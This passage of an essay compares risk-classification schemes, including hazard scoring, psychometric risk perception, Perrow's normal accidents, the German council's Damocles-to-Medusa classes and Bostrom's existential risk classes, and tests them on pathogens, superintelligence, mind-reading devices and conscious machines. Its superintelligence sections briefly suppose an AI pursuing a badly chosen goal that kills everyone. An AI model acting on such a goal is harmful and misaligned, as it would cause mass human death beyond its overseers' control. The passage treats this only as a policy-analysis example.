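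Hohenemser and his co-authors called a hazard's full set of 12 scores its "hazardousness". In pilot experiments, lay people understood these profiles of scores, which seemed to capture much of what worried them about hazards. That is encouraging, because a classification is more reliable if people who did not devise it can use it. But the experiments were only pilots and tested familiar kinds of harm, so they can't show whether people would agree about the scores of a machine that hasn't been built.

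### What people mean by "risky"

The Oregon psychologists began with the policy question "How safe is safe enough?" The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried to answer it in 1969 by looking at the risks society already tolerated. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed trial and error had produced a roughly ideal balance of risks and benefits. He concluded that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity twice as beneficial. He also concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives.

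Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted that existing risks reveal what people find acceptable, so in 1978 they asked people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses judge 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power.

The next year, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's article *Rating the Risks* compared the League's answers with those of students, members of a business club and a small group of risk experts. Each person ranked the 30 items, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. An item that seemed 20 times as risky would score 200.

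The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list. The business club ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. The experts thought swimming, surgery, X-rays and electric power were riskier than the other groups did.

The researchers then compared these judgements with estimates of annual deaths, which they had for 25 of the items. The experts' scores followed the death tolls closely, as if "risk" meant deaths per year, while the lay people's scores followed them only moderately. Ignorance of the death tolls can't fully explain the difference, because when researchers asked lay people for the number of deaths instead of the risk, their answers were fairly close to the technical estimates.

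Lay people and experts did disagree about how bad a nuclear accident could be, so their dispute was partly about facts and not only about what "risk" means. Nearly 40% of the respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer.

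### Dread and the unknown

To find out what else mattered, the psychologists asked people to rate each item on nine scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, reproduce the questions, which concern:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily;
- whether death comes immediately or later;
- how well the people exposed understand the risk;
- how well science understands it;
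- whether personal skill or care can prevent death or serious injury;
- whether the risk is new or familiar;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once;
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread;
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Factor analysis reduced the nine scales to two factors. Items that score high on "dread risk" tend to be catastrophic, fatal and frightening. Items that score high on "unknown risk" tend to be new, delayed and poorly understood, and in the 1978 study they also tended to be involuntary. Technologies that harm the body in similar ways can score very differently on these factors. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but nuclear power was at or near the extreme on all the undesirable traits, while participants saw X-rays as more familiar, less dreadful and less likely to kill.

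A larger study found the same two factors and a third, the number of people exposed to the risk. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) report that 90 women and 85 men in that study rated 90 items, including hair dyes and bicycles, on 18 traits.

Of these factors, dread best predicts how much lay people want a hazard's risk reduced and how strictly they want it regulated; the more they dread it, the more they want of both. Dread can have serious consequences even when it is out of proportion to the deaths. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and his colleagues suggested that people treat some accidents as warnings of worse ones to come, particularly when they think nobody fully understands the technology.

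The classes in the 1983 study thus describe the hazards themselves, while the psychologists' factors describe how people perceive them. A chemical might score high on persistence because it stays in the soil for 30 years, but it scores high on dread only if people are afraid of it. A frightening newspaper story about the chemical could raise its dread score overnight without changing its persistence score.

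### Do the factors depend on the questions?

Factor analysis can only find patterns in the traits that researchers supply, so a different list may produce different factors. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005), in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, collected 39 traits relevant to harm to nature. They asked 125 lay people to rate 83 hazards, with each person using only some of the traits. The ratings produced six factors, including damage to ecosystems, benefits to people and loss of beauty, which a study that asked only about human deaths would not have found.

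The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found something similar when he studied attitudes to nuclear waste and to an accident like the one at Chernobyl. Besides the three usual factors, he found a fourth for risks that people consider unnatural and immoral. Someone might object to an artificial hell or a mind-altering device on those grounds, but the original nine scales did not measure such objections.

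Another way to test the factors is to ask people to compare hazards without giving them a list of traits. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, and drew a map from the answers. It differed from the map that factor analysis produced for the same 18 hazards. For example, people thought homicide was similar to war and terrorism, although its scores on the supplied traits were very different from theirs. They seem to have grouped the three as acts of violence.

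Direct comparison has a drawback too, because people may judge hazards to be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. In another study, participants judged nuclear and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps only because both produce electricity. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that there is "no universal cognitive map" of hazards.

The factors seem to depend less on the choice of hazards than on the choice of traits. When researchers divided nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport, reactor accidents and so on, the factors hardly changed.

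### Do averages describe anyone?

The usual method averages everyone's ratings before looking for factors, and the average may not describe how any individual thinks. Slovic and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between dread and perceived risk in the averaged data. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that neither helps to predict the other.) When they compared individuals' ratings of one hazard at a time, the average correlation was 0.19. People who dreaded a technology more than others did were only slightly more likely to consider it riskier.

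Willis and his colleagues think critics have misread this drop. The second calculation stopped averaging, but it also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Almost everyone may dread nuclear power more than bicycles and also consider it riskier, even if dread is a poor guide to which of two neighbours considers nuclear power riskier. Classifying hazards requires comparing them with one another.

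Nancy Kraus and Slovic ran a fairer test in 1988, using descriptions of 32 unnamed hazards and comparing the hazards separately for each person. In the averaged data, seven traits explained between 92 and 96% of the variation in perceived risk. For individuals, the typical figure was 69%, but it ranged from 27 to 98%, so the traits explained much of how most participants judged risk but very little of how a few of them did. Averaging therefore makes people's thinking look more orderly than it is, though by less than the fall from 0.68 to 0.19 suggests.

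The averages also hide disagreement about how risk relates to benefit. In one study, some participants thought highly beneficial activities were also risky, while others thought the most beneficial activities were the safest. Averaging the two groups might show no connection between risk and benefit, even though both groups saw one.

### Other countries and later decades

Most of the early participants were Americans, many of them from one town in Oregon. *Risk Perception in Poland* (Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic, 1990) compared results from four countries. Two factors explained about 58% of the variation in the ratings in Hungary and about 74% in Norway. The factors resembled the American ones but were not identical.

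The Polish study was a harder test because it changed the list of hazards. While the country was still communist, 140 Poles used 15 traits to rate 27 items from the American list and 13 local ones, including social tensions and shortages of medicine. Two factors, dread (46%) and the unknown (26%), explained 72% of the variation. Shortages and social tensions scored fairly high on both, and nuclear power was less extreme than in the other countries. The study shows that people can place a social problem on the map, but because they were still rating the risk of dying, it doesn't show that the map can represent harms other than death.

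Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study, using the same 30 items, with 83 Americans recruited online in August 2013. They removed eight for not reading the instructions. The order of perceived risks had hardly changed since 1978, and the same two factors explained it. Handguns now ranked first and nuclear power second, and food colouring was among the items participants considered safest.

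The contents of the factors had shifted, though. Dread influenced the results more than it had in 1978, and involuntary and uncontrollable risks contributed more to it. Lack of choice had also been part of the dread factor in Poland. The word "dread" therefore does not always refer to the same mixture of traits from study to study.

These findings have affected how governments think about risk, and a German advisory council later made public concern one of its criteria for classifying risks.

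### The four test technologies on these scales

Measurement would be especially useful for artificial intelligence, because *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes existing ways of categorising such risks as "fairly subjective". But the 30 items in the 1978 study do not include AI, and the 2013 repeat added no items. The table below applies the two methods to the test technologies. The positions on the psychologists' map are guesses, since only a survey could establish them.

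| Technology | Class under the 1983 rules | Likely position on the psychologists' map |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Extreme on several factors: made to kill, and a possible rare catastrophe | High dread; the unknown score depends on the disease |
| Artificial superintelligence | Rare catastrophe, if one accepts the predicted death toll | High dread and highly unknown |
| Mind-reading devices | Probably extreme on none | Unknown, and perhaps dreaded, but not fatal |
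| Conscious machines | Probably extreme on none | Unknown, with little reason to fear death |

Both methods work best for the pathogens. Their makers intend them to kill people, so they get the highest score for intentionality. Researchers can use past epidemics to estimate how far a disease might spread and how long it might last. The 1983 scheme also separates the pathogens from superintelligence, whose builders may intend no harm, whereas Sandberg's group for mass death includes both.

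Superintelligence is much harder to score. Its maximum death toll could be the whole human population, but its annual death toll is zero, and nobody can calculate the average time between events that have never happened. Experts who disagree about whether it could kill everyone would give it different scores, so scoring it would not settle their disagreement. The same problem would arise with any unprecedented technology, including mirror bacteria.

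The mind-reading device is grouped with aspirin and skateboards because it need not kill or injure anyone. If a government scanned the entire population, the device might score high for the number of people exposed, but no descriptor measures what those people lose. The psychologists' questions about choice and control seem closer to autonomy, but they are about whether people choose to face a risk of death and whether they can avoid it. A citizen who can no longer think freely has been harmed even if her life is safe. She might give the device the highest score for dread, but researchers couldn't tell from that score why it frightened her.

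Two of the 12 descriptors cover harm to nonhumans, but both count the deaths of animals and plants. A conscious machine that spent 1,000 years in pain without being switched off would add nothing to either, even if someone counted it as a living thing. The psychologists' scales record how people feel about a hazard, so they could show that the public was worried about the machine, but not what the machine itself feels.

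## Perrow's accident-prone systems and the German council's six risk classes

The American sociologist Charles Perrow and the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a panel of scientists that advises the German government, both proposed policies for each class in their schemes, unlike the psychologists and the researchers who scored 93 hazards. Perrow looked at how the parts of a technological system affect one another. The council looked mainly at how likely a harm is, how large it could be, and how much anyone knows about either.

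In *Managing Technological Hazards*, Kates suggested that the technologies most likely to take people by surprise are those with the properties Perrow had identified. He thought Perrow's approach might explain these surprises, which his own group's scores did not.

### Complexity and coupling

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow found no coherent theory of accidents in engineering or social science. In *Normal accidents* (1984), he tried to supply one to cover everything from nuclear power to shipping and DNA research. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory, which depends on two properties of a system.

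The first is interactive complexity. A system is complex if small failures in different parts can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators can't quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can cause trouble somewhere that seems unrelated. Perrow calls the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, operators can easily see that the later stages have stopped because a machine earlier in the line broke down.

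The other property is tight coupling, which means that a failure in one part quickly affects the rest. Tightly coupled systems have little slack. Their steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, and operators have few substitutes if something is missing. A university, by contrast, is loosely coupled. If a lecturer is ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can come back next week.

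The two properties together give four groups:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, DNA research |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools | Universities, research firms, government agencies with several goals |

A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but engineers can usually understand what went wrong because a single part broke. Perrow calls this a component failure accident. Problems at a university can be baffling, but people there have time to sort them out. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled can fail in a way that nobody understands and leave nobody time to work it out. Perrow calls this a "system accident" or "normal accident". "Normal" means that the possibility of such an accident is built into the system, not that it happens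 often.

### Four failures in thirteen seconds

Three Mile Island is Perrow's main example. In that type of reactor, one loop of water carries heat away from the radioactive core. A second loop takes the heat from the first, turns to steam and drives the turbine. According to a university course's *Book Review* of Perrow's book, four things went wrong within 13 seconds:

1. The pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and caused a false signal.
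2. Emergency pumps started, but they were pumping against valves that workers had closed during maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this.
3. As heat and pressure built up in the first loop, a relief valve opened to let some of the water out. It should have closed again once the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact, the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

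The reactor had shut down automatically, but radioactive decay kept heating the fuel. More pumps began forcing cold water into the core. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water in the core, so they relied on readings from a connected tank called the pressurizer, which seemed to be filling up. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, because a shock could then break the pipes. They therefore reduced the flow of cold water while the core was losing water through the stuck valve.

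The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and released about 120,000 litres. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article, more than half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who had just arrived had not worked out what was happening.

The article says the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures separately. Complexity hid the connection between them, and tight coupling left little time to find it. In this design, the equipment that carried heat from the first loop to the second could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) gives 15 and 30 minutes for two rival designs.

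Designers can't prepare for every combination of failures. Perrow says the plant had one or two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of those combinations would be harmless, but there are too many to check, and each safety device adds more parts that can fail.

The official commission on the accident mostly blamed the operators. Perrow disagreed and wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He even claimed that the accident was not preventable.

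That claim is open to doubt, because a very similar accident had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also reduced the flow of cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of its capacity, and they found the fault before the core was damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wrote a memo warning about the operators' mistake, but his colleagues were still considering it when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

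Perrow answers that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. American nuclear plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody could have remembered them all in an emergency. The company issued new instructions soon after the accident, but these proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later. Even so, a light that showed the valve's real position might well have prevented this accident. Perrow's argument is stronger as a claim about reactors in general, because engineers who rule out one combination of failures still leave many others.

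### What to abandon, restrict or improve

Near the end of his 1984 book, Perrow sorts high-risk systems into three groups, each with its own policy:

| Policy | Systems |
|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons and nuclear power |
| Restrict | DNA research and production, some marine transport |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, airliners and air traffic control, mines, fossil-fuel power stations, motor vehicles |

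Perrow's policies depend on more than the four groups in the earlier table. Chemical plants and nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, but he would keep the chemical plants and close the nuclear ones. He also considers how many people a system could kill and how hard it would be to do without it. In his view, other energy sources could replace nuclear power, but a modern economy could hardly manage without chemicals.

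"Improve" can mean changing a system's structure as well as taking more care. *Accidents, Normal* gives the example of air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled when rules kept aircraft further apart and gave them separate routes. A delay to one aircraft then had less effect on the others.

Later disasters only partly support the theory. In *Normal Accidents*, an article in The Montreal Review written after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Perrow recalls predicting in 1984 that a major nuclear disaster would happen within a decade. Chernobyl followed two years later. But he says neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because people could have prevented both. He says the same of the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which he estimates killed 4,000 to 10,000 people.

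The deadliest accidents therefore came from ordinary negligence and bad decisions. If so, the case for closing nuclear plants depends less on unpreventable accidents than on the damage any accident there might do. This also makes it harder to justify tolerating chemical plants. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal in other circumstances. Perrow concludes that killing thousands of people at once is difficult, because it requires the wrong wind, the wrong time of day and no warning. But this means that luck kept those 17 releases from being deadlier, and a future release could still kill thousands.

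### Can good organisations prevent such accidents?

Complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Perrow acknowledged in 1984 that he had placed the systems on his chart by his own judgement, because nobody had a reliable way to measure either. He also changed how he used the terms. In 1981 he called systems "tightly coupled" if their parts were highly interactive, which is close to what he later called complexity.

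Others have used the terms differently again. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, from a US government website on patient safety, calls a system tightly coupled if a process must finish within a certain time once it starts. It concludes that many health care organisations are complex but only hospitals are tightly coupled, though ambulance services might also fit its definition.

Without a measure, people risk arguing in a circle by deciding that a system must have been complex because it had a baffling accident. Engineers can gauge coupling by timing how long operators have before a fault becomes serious, as with the reactors that boil dry in two minutes or 30. No comparable test exists for complexity, because it depends on interactions that nobody has thought of yet.

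Another objection is that some complex, tightly coupled organisations have very few accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, where jets land at short intervals on a moving deck crowded with fuel and explosives. They attributed the carriers' good safety record to constant training, learning from mistakes and a commitment to safety at every level. This view became known as high reliability theory.

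The carriers also seem to have solved a problem that Perrow considered almost insoluble. He argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because there is no time for discussion, whereas complex systems need people on the spot who can respond to the unexpected. On a carrier, the officers are normally in charge, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing.

Perrow's reply relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against the record of American nuclear forces. One of his cases is from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sent pilots running to fighter planes armed with nuclear weapons.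 An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

Sagan found that high reliability theory did not fit this record. Military units often failed to learn from such incidents because admitting mistakes would have harmed their own interests. He also argued that extra safety devices can do more harm than good, as the alarm at Volk Field nearly did.

But no planes took off, and the two sides disagree about what that shows. Someone who accepts Perrow's theory sees how close the system came to disaster, while someone who believes in high reliability credits an alert officer with preventing one. Counting near misses won't settle the disagreement unless both sides first agree on what a near miss is evidence of.

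The systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features as Perrow, but *High reliability organizations* describes her as more confident that people can manage them. She identifies the states that a system must never enter and designs controls to keep it out of them, so engineers don't have to foresee every combination of failures that might lead there. At Three Mile Island, the rule would have been that water must always cover the core. The approach works only if operators can tell when the rule is being broken, and the operators at Three Mile Island had no gauge that showed whether water covered the core.

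### The council's nine criteria

The German council's scheme, published in its 1998 report, sorts risks, so it can include earthquakes and climate change as well as technologies. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn did most of the work on it. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, use eight criteria. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, list nine, because they treat fairness separately:

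| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Extent of damage | How many deaths, injuries or other losses could there be? |
| Probability of occurrence | How likely is the damage? |
| Incertitude | How unsure are the experts? |
| Ubiquity | How widely could the damage spread? |
| Persistency | How long could it last? |
| Reversibility | Could people restore things to how they were? |
| Delay effect | How much time passes between the cause and the damage? |
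| Violation of equity | Do some people bear the risk while others get the benefits? |
| Potential of mobilisation | Could the risk cause protest, conflict or distress? |

Several of these resemble the traits in the study of 93 hazards, and others come from research on how people perceive risk. Incertitude, the important addition, describes the state of the experts' knowledge.

The council also sorts risks into normal, intermediate and intolerable areas. Experts understand normal risks well, and the possible damage is limited, so governments can simply compare costs and benefits. Intermediate risks are too serious or too uncertain for this routine method. Intolerable risks call for a ban or urgent action. The council's policies aim to move risks into the normal area rather than eliminate them.

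### Six classes and five questions

For risks outside the normal area, or that the public doesn't accept as normal, the council uses six classes with names from Greek legend:

| Class | Pattern | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low probability, high damage | Nuclear power, dams | Reduce the possible damage |
| Cyclops | Uncertain probability, high damage | Earthquakes, nuclear early-warning systems | Find out the probability |
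| Pythia | Uncertain probability and damage | Some genetic engineering | Take precautions and do more research |
| Pandora | Uncertain probability and damage; effects spread widely and last | Chemicals that build up in the environment | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High probability and damage, after a long delay | Climate change | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but great public concern | Electromagnetic fields | Build confidence |

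Damocles sat at a banquet under a sword that hung by a thread. The Cyclops had one eye, so the name suits a risk that experts can see only one side of. Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, gave ambiguous prophecies. Pandora's box released evils that nobody could put back. Cassandra made accurate predictions that nobody believed. The sight of Medusa turned people to stone.

The main strategy is science and engineering for the Damocles and Cyclops classes, precaution for Pythia and Pandora, and public discussion for Cassandra and Medusa. A government may use the other two strategies as well.

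The definitions can be arranged as a decision tree with five questions:

1. Can experts estimate the worst damage? If not, go to question 2. If so, go to question 3.
2. Would the effects spread widely, last a long time and be hard to reverse? If so, the class is Pandora. If not, it is Pythia.
3. Is the possible damage high? If so, go to question 4. If not, go to question 5.
4. How likely is the damage? If nobody knows, the class is Cyclops. If it is unlikely, the class is Damocles. If it is likely but a long way off, the class is Cassandra. If it is likely and near, the risk is intolerable, and the answer is a ban or a rapid switch to something else.
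5. Is the public far more worried than the experts? If so, the class is Medusa. If not, the risk is normal.

A large dam belongs in the Damocles class because many people live downstream, engineers can estimate how many, and well-built dams seldom fail. The strategy would be to reduce the possible damage, for example by lowering the water level or moving people out of the valley.

The German council put cars in none of its six risk classes, because it left out accidents that are small individually but kill many people in total. Perrow's scheme does cover cars, although it is supposed to be about catastrophes.

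Damocles also includes nuclear plants and large chemical works, which Perrow puts in different policy groups. The schemes differ even more on whether the probability of a nuclear accident is known. Putting nuclear power under Damocles assumes that experts can tell an accident is unlikely. If Perrow is right that some accidents come from combinations of failures nobody has foreseen, any estimate of the probability leaves those accidents out, and nuclear power belongs under Cyclops. The council also recommends backup systems as one measure against Damocles risks, but Sagan warns that these can themselves cause accidents.

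### A risk can change class without changing

Three of the council's classes, Cyclops, Pythia and Pandora, depend on what experts don't know. New research can therefore move a risk to another class even if the danger stays the same. Klinke and Renn illustrate this with an imaginary chemical that factories use worldwide and that may cause permanent harm.

At first the chemical belongs to Pandora. If governments stop it spreading everywhere, it moves to Pythia. If scientists then work out how much damage it could do, it moves to Cyclops. If they also find that the damage is unlikely, it moves to Damocles, and further safety measures may make it a normal risk. If they instead find that the damage is likely but far in the future, it moves to Cassandra.

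The first of these moves reflects a real change, because the chemical no longer spreads so widely. The moves from Pythia to Cyclops and from Cyclops to Damocles reflect only what scientists have learned about the chemical, which is just as poisonous as before.

This makes the classes useful for planning research, since each one shows which fact is missing, but a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is. A harmless substance and a deadly one could both be in Pythia because nobody had tested them. A technology's class also needs a date, since new research can change it. In the study of 93 hazards, new evidence might correct a score, but ignorance was not itself one of the traits.

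### The quarrel over genetically modified crops

Klinke and Renn put some uses of genetic engineering in farming and food production in the Pythia class, because nobody could yet estimate the greatest possible damage or its probability. The strategy for this class is to limit where and when people use the technology while scientists learn more. For example, a government might allow a modified crop only in a few trial fields far from related wild plants.

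In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops then on sale were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. It also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. If the classification depended only on what scientists know, most modified crops would now count as a normal risk, and the dispute over them would largely have ended.

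The argument continued because it was about more than missing facts. Klinke and Renn distinguish uncertainty from what they call ambiguity, in which people agree on the data but disagree about what it means or whether it matters. In their example, most analysts agree that pesticide residue in food poses an extremely low risk to health, but many people still want strict rules.

Much of the opposition to modified crops is similar. Some people object to companies owning patents on seeds, and some consider the crops unnatural. Organic farmers may worry about losing their certification because of pollen from a neighbour's field, even if the food is safe. Another feeding trial on rats would not resolve any of these objections.

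Two people could therefore accept the same studies and still choose different classes. One would put the crops under Medusa, because the public is more worried than the experts. The other would count patents and pollen as real harms under "extent of damage". The decision tree doesn't show who is right, because it starts with an estimate of the damage and they disagree about what counts as damage.

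### When the public is right to worry

Putting a risk in the Medusa class means assuming that the experts are right and the public is wrong. For electromagnetic fields, the experts' judgement has held up fairly well. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

BSE, or "mad cow disease", shows how a serious risk could be wrongly placed in the Medusa class. In 1989 a British expert committee called the risk to human beings remote. Many people were still afraid of beef, and in 1990 the agriculture minister tried to reassure them by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. BSE then fitted the Medusa pattern almost perfectly. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people, and it has since killed 178 in Britain.

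By 1999 Klinke and Renn had classed BSE under Pythia, which was reasonable but too late for people who had already eaten infected beef. Their scheme calls for the government to calm public fear of a product classed under Medusa, but to restrict the product if it is classed under Pythia.

Klinke and Renn do include some protection against this mistake. They recommend continuing research into Medusa risks and giving the people affected a say in decisions, because information alone won't convince them. They also count stress and illness caused by fear as real harm. If the British government had taken this approach in 1990 and paid for more research, it might have found the danger sooner.

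People may also have good reasons for distrust even when the experts are right about the size of the risk. Klinke and Renn mention the trains that carried nuclear waste across Germany in "Castor" containers. Radiation exceeded the legal limit in isolated cases, and Klinke and Renn consider the danger to health small. But in 1998 Germans learned that the nuclear industry had known about the contamination for years and had not told the authorities.

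### The four test technologies in both schemes

Perrow's scheme covers accidents, but many of the dangers in Dvorsky's list are not accidents. The council's scheme can include deliberate harm, but the class a risk falls into depends on who is asked.

| Technology | Perrow's scheme | The council's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponised pathogens | Covers an escape from a laboratory, but not an attack | Cyclops; a new organism could be Pythia or Pandora |
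| Artificial superintelligence | Complex and tightly coupled, but the danger may not be an accident | No clear answer |
| Mind-reading devices | Does not cover deliberate misuse | Probably Medusa |
| Conscious machines | Does not cover suffering during normal operation | Pythia, if the machine's pain counts as damage |

Perrow counts DNA research among his complex, tightly coupled systems, and he would restrict it. But a pathogen can also escape through a simple component failure that better maintenance could have prevented. A former official of the Soviet weapons programme said the 1979 anthrax leak happened because workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it. Klinke and Renn put biological weapons in the Cyclops class, along with nuclear and chemical ones, because human behaviour makes the probability of their use uncertain. Mirror bacteria would fit the Pandora class better,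 since they might spread everywhere and nobody could remove them.

Superintelligence fits Perrow's two properties well, because nobody would fully understand how it worked and it could act faster than people could respond. But his normal accidents begin when something fails, whereas a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could kill everyone even if every part worked as its builders intended.

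The decision tree gives no single answer for superintelligence because experts disagree at almost every question:

- Someone who thinks it could kill everyone, but can't say how likely that is, would choose Cyclops.
- Someone who thinks the disaster is likely but decades away would choose Cassandra.
- Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the damage, but expects it to be worldwide and permanent, would choose Pandora.
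- Someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated would choose Medusa.

The choice of class matters because the policies conflict. Under Pandora, governments would look for substitutes and limit the technology's use, while under Medusa they would try to reassure the public. For Cyclops, Klinke and Renn suggest measures including compulsory insurance and strict liability, which makes companies pay for damage even if they were not careless. These two measures would be useless for extinction risks because nobody could collect compensation afterwards.

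For cases where experts disagree, Klinke and Renn recommend methods such as a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Such a survey might reveal why experts disagree about superintelligence, but it could not supply accident records like those that help engineers agree about dams.

The council's classes leave out some concerns that its criteria include, as the example of the mind-reading device shows. Two of the nine criteria would apply if a police state scanned its critics, because the police would benefit while citizens bore the risk, and the scanning would violate people's interests and values. But no class depends on fairness, and a conflict over values matters mainly in the Medusa class, where experts consider the harm small. If officials counted only deaths and injuries, they would put the device in that class and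 conclude that the public needed reassurance.

Perrow considers danger to operators, passengers, bystanders and future generations. A conscious machine would be the system itself, so it fits none of these groups, and it could suffer without anything going wrong. The German council's Pythia class seems to suit this danger better, since experts can't say whether the machine would suffer at all. But Klinke and Renn define risks as possible effects that the vast majority of human beings would consider unwelcome. If most people did not mind a machine's pain, it would not count as a risk under that definition, however bad the pain was.

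## Bostrom's classes of existential risk, sorted by outcome

Sandberg sorted Dvorsky's technologies into three kinds of danger, but in *Objectively evil technology* he suggests that they could all cause existential risk, "or at least bad enough approximations". Whether he is right depends on which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified those outcomes in 2002 and again in 2013.

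Unlike Perrow and the German council, Bostrom sorts risks by their outcome for humanity. An engineered virus and an asteroid can be in the same class because either could kill everyone.

### The grid of scope and severity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first sorted risks of every size by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Scope could be personal, local or global, and intensity could be endurable or terminal, which gave six types of risk. For example, a stolen car is a personal endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal.

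Bostrom's "terminal" category includes harms that don't kill. He counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner because it permanently takes away the life they hoped to lead. Permanent tyranny over the whole world could be terminal for humanity in the same way.

In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced intensity with three levels of severity and added future generations to the scope:

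| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Many generations | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Almost all future generations | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | **Existential risk** |

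*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) calls Bostrom's inclusion of ageing "perhaps controversial" and traces it to his transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits.

In 2002 Bostrom called a ten-year Nazi-style empire "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. In his new grid, from 2013, he put a short-lived global tyranny in the "crushing" column. It falls short of an existential catastrophe only because later generations escape it. This classification seems fairer to the people who would live under the tyranny.

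Bostrom gives priority to existential risks because of the number of people who might live in the future. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for another billion years.

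If Earth supported a billion people for a billion years, they would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. The calculation assumes that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today, which many people doubt.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

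Bostrom's first four classes take their names partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. Three of the definitions refer to "posthumanity", a society of beings who, through technology, have much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

| Class | What happens | Some of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate | Misused nanotechnology, nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid |
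| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | Exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that achieves very little of what is possible and desirable | Takeover by one uploaded mind, a repressive world government |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value | Evolution that favours only the most efficient, conquest by aliens |

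Each class also has an entry for "something unforeseen". Bostrom thought bangs were much more likely than crunches, and shrieks likely enough to take seriously.

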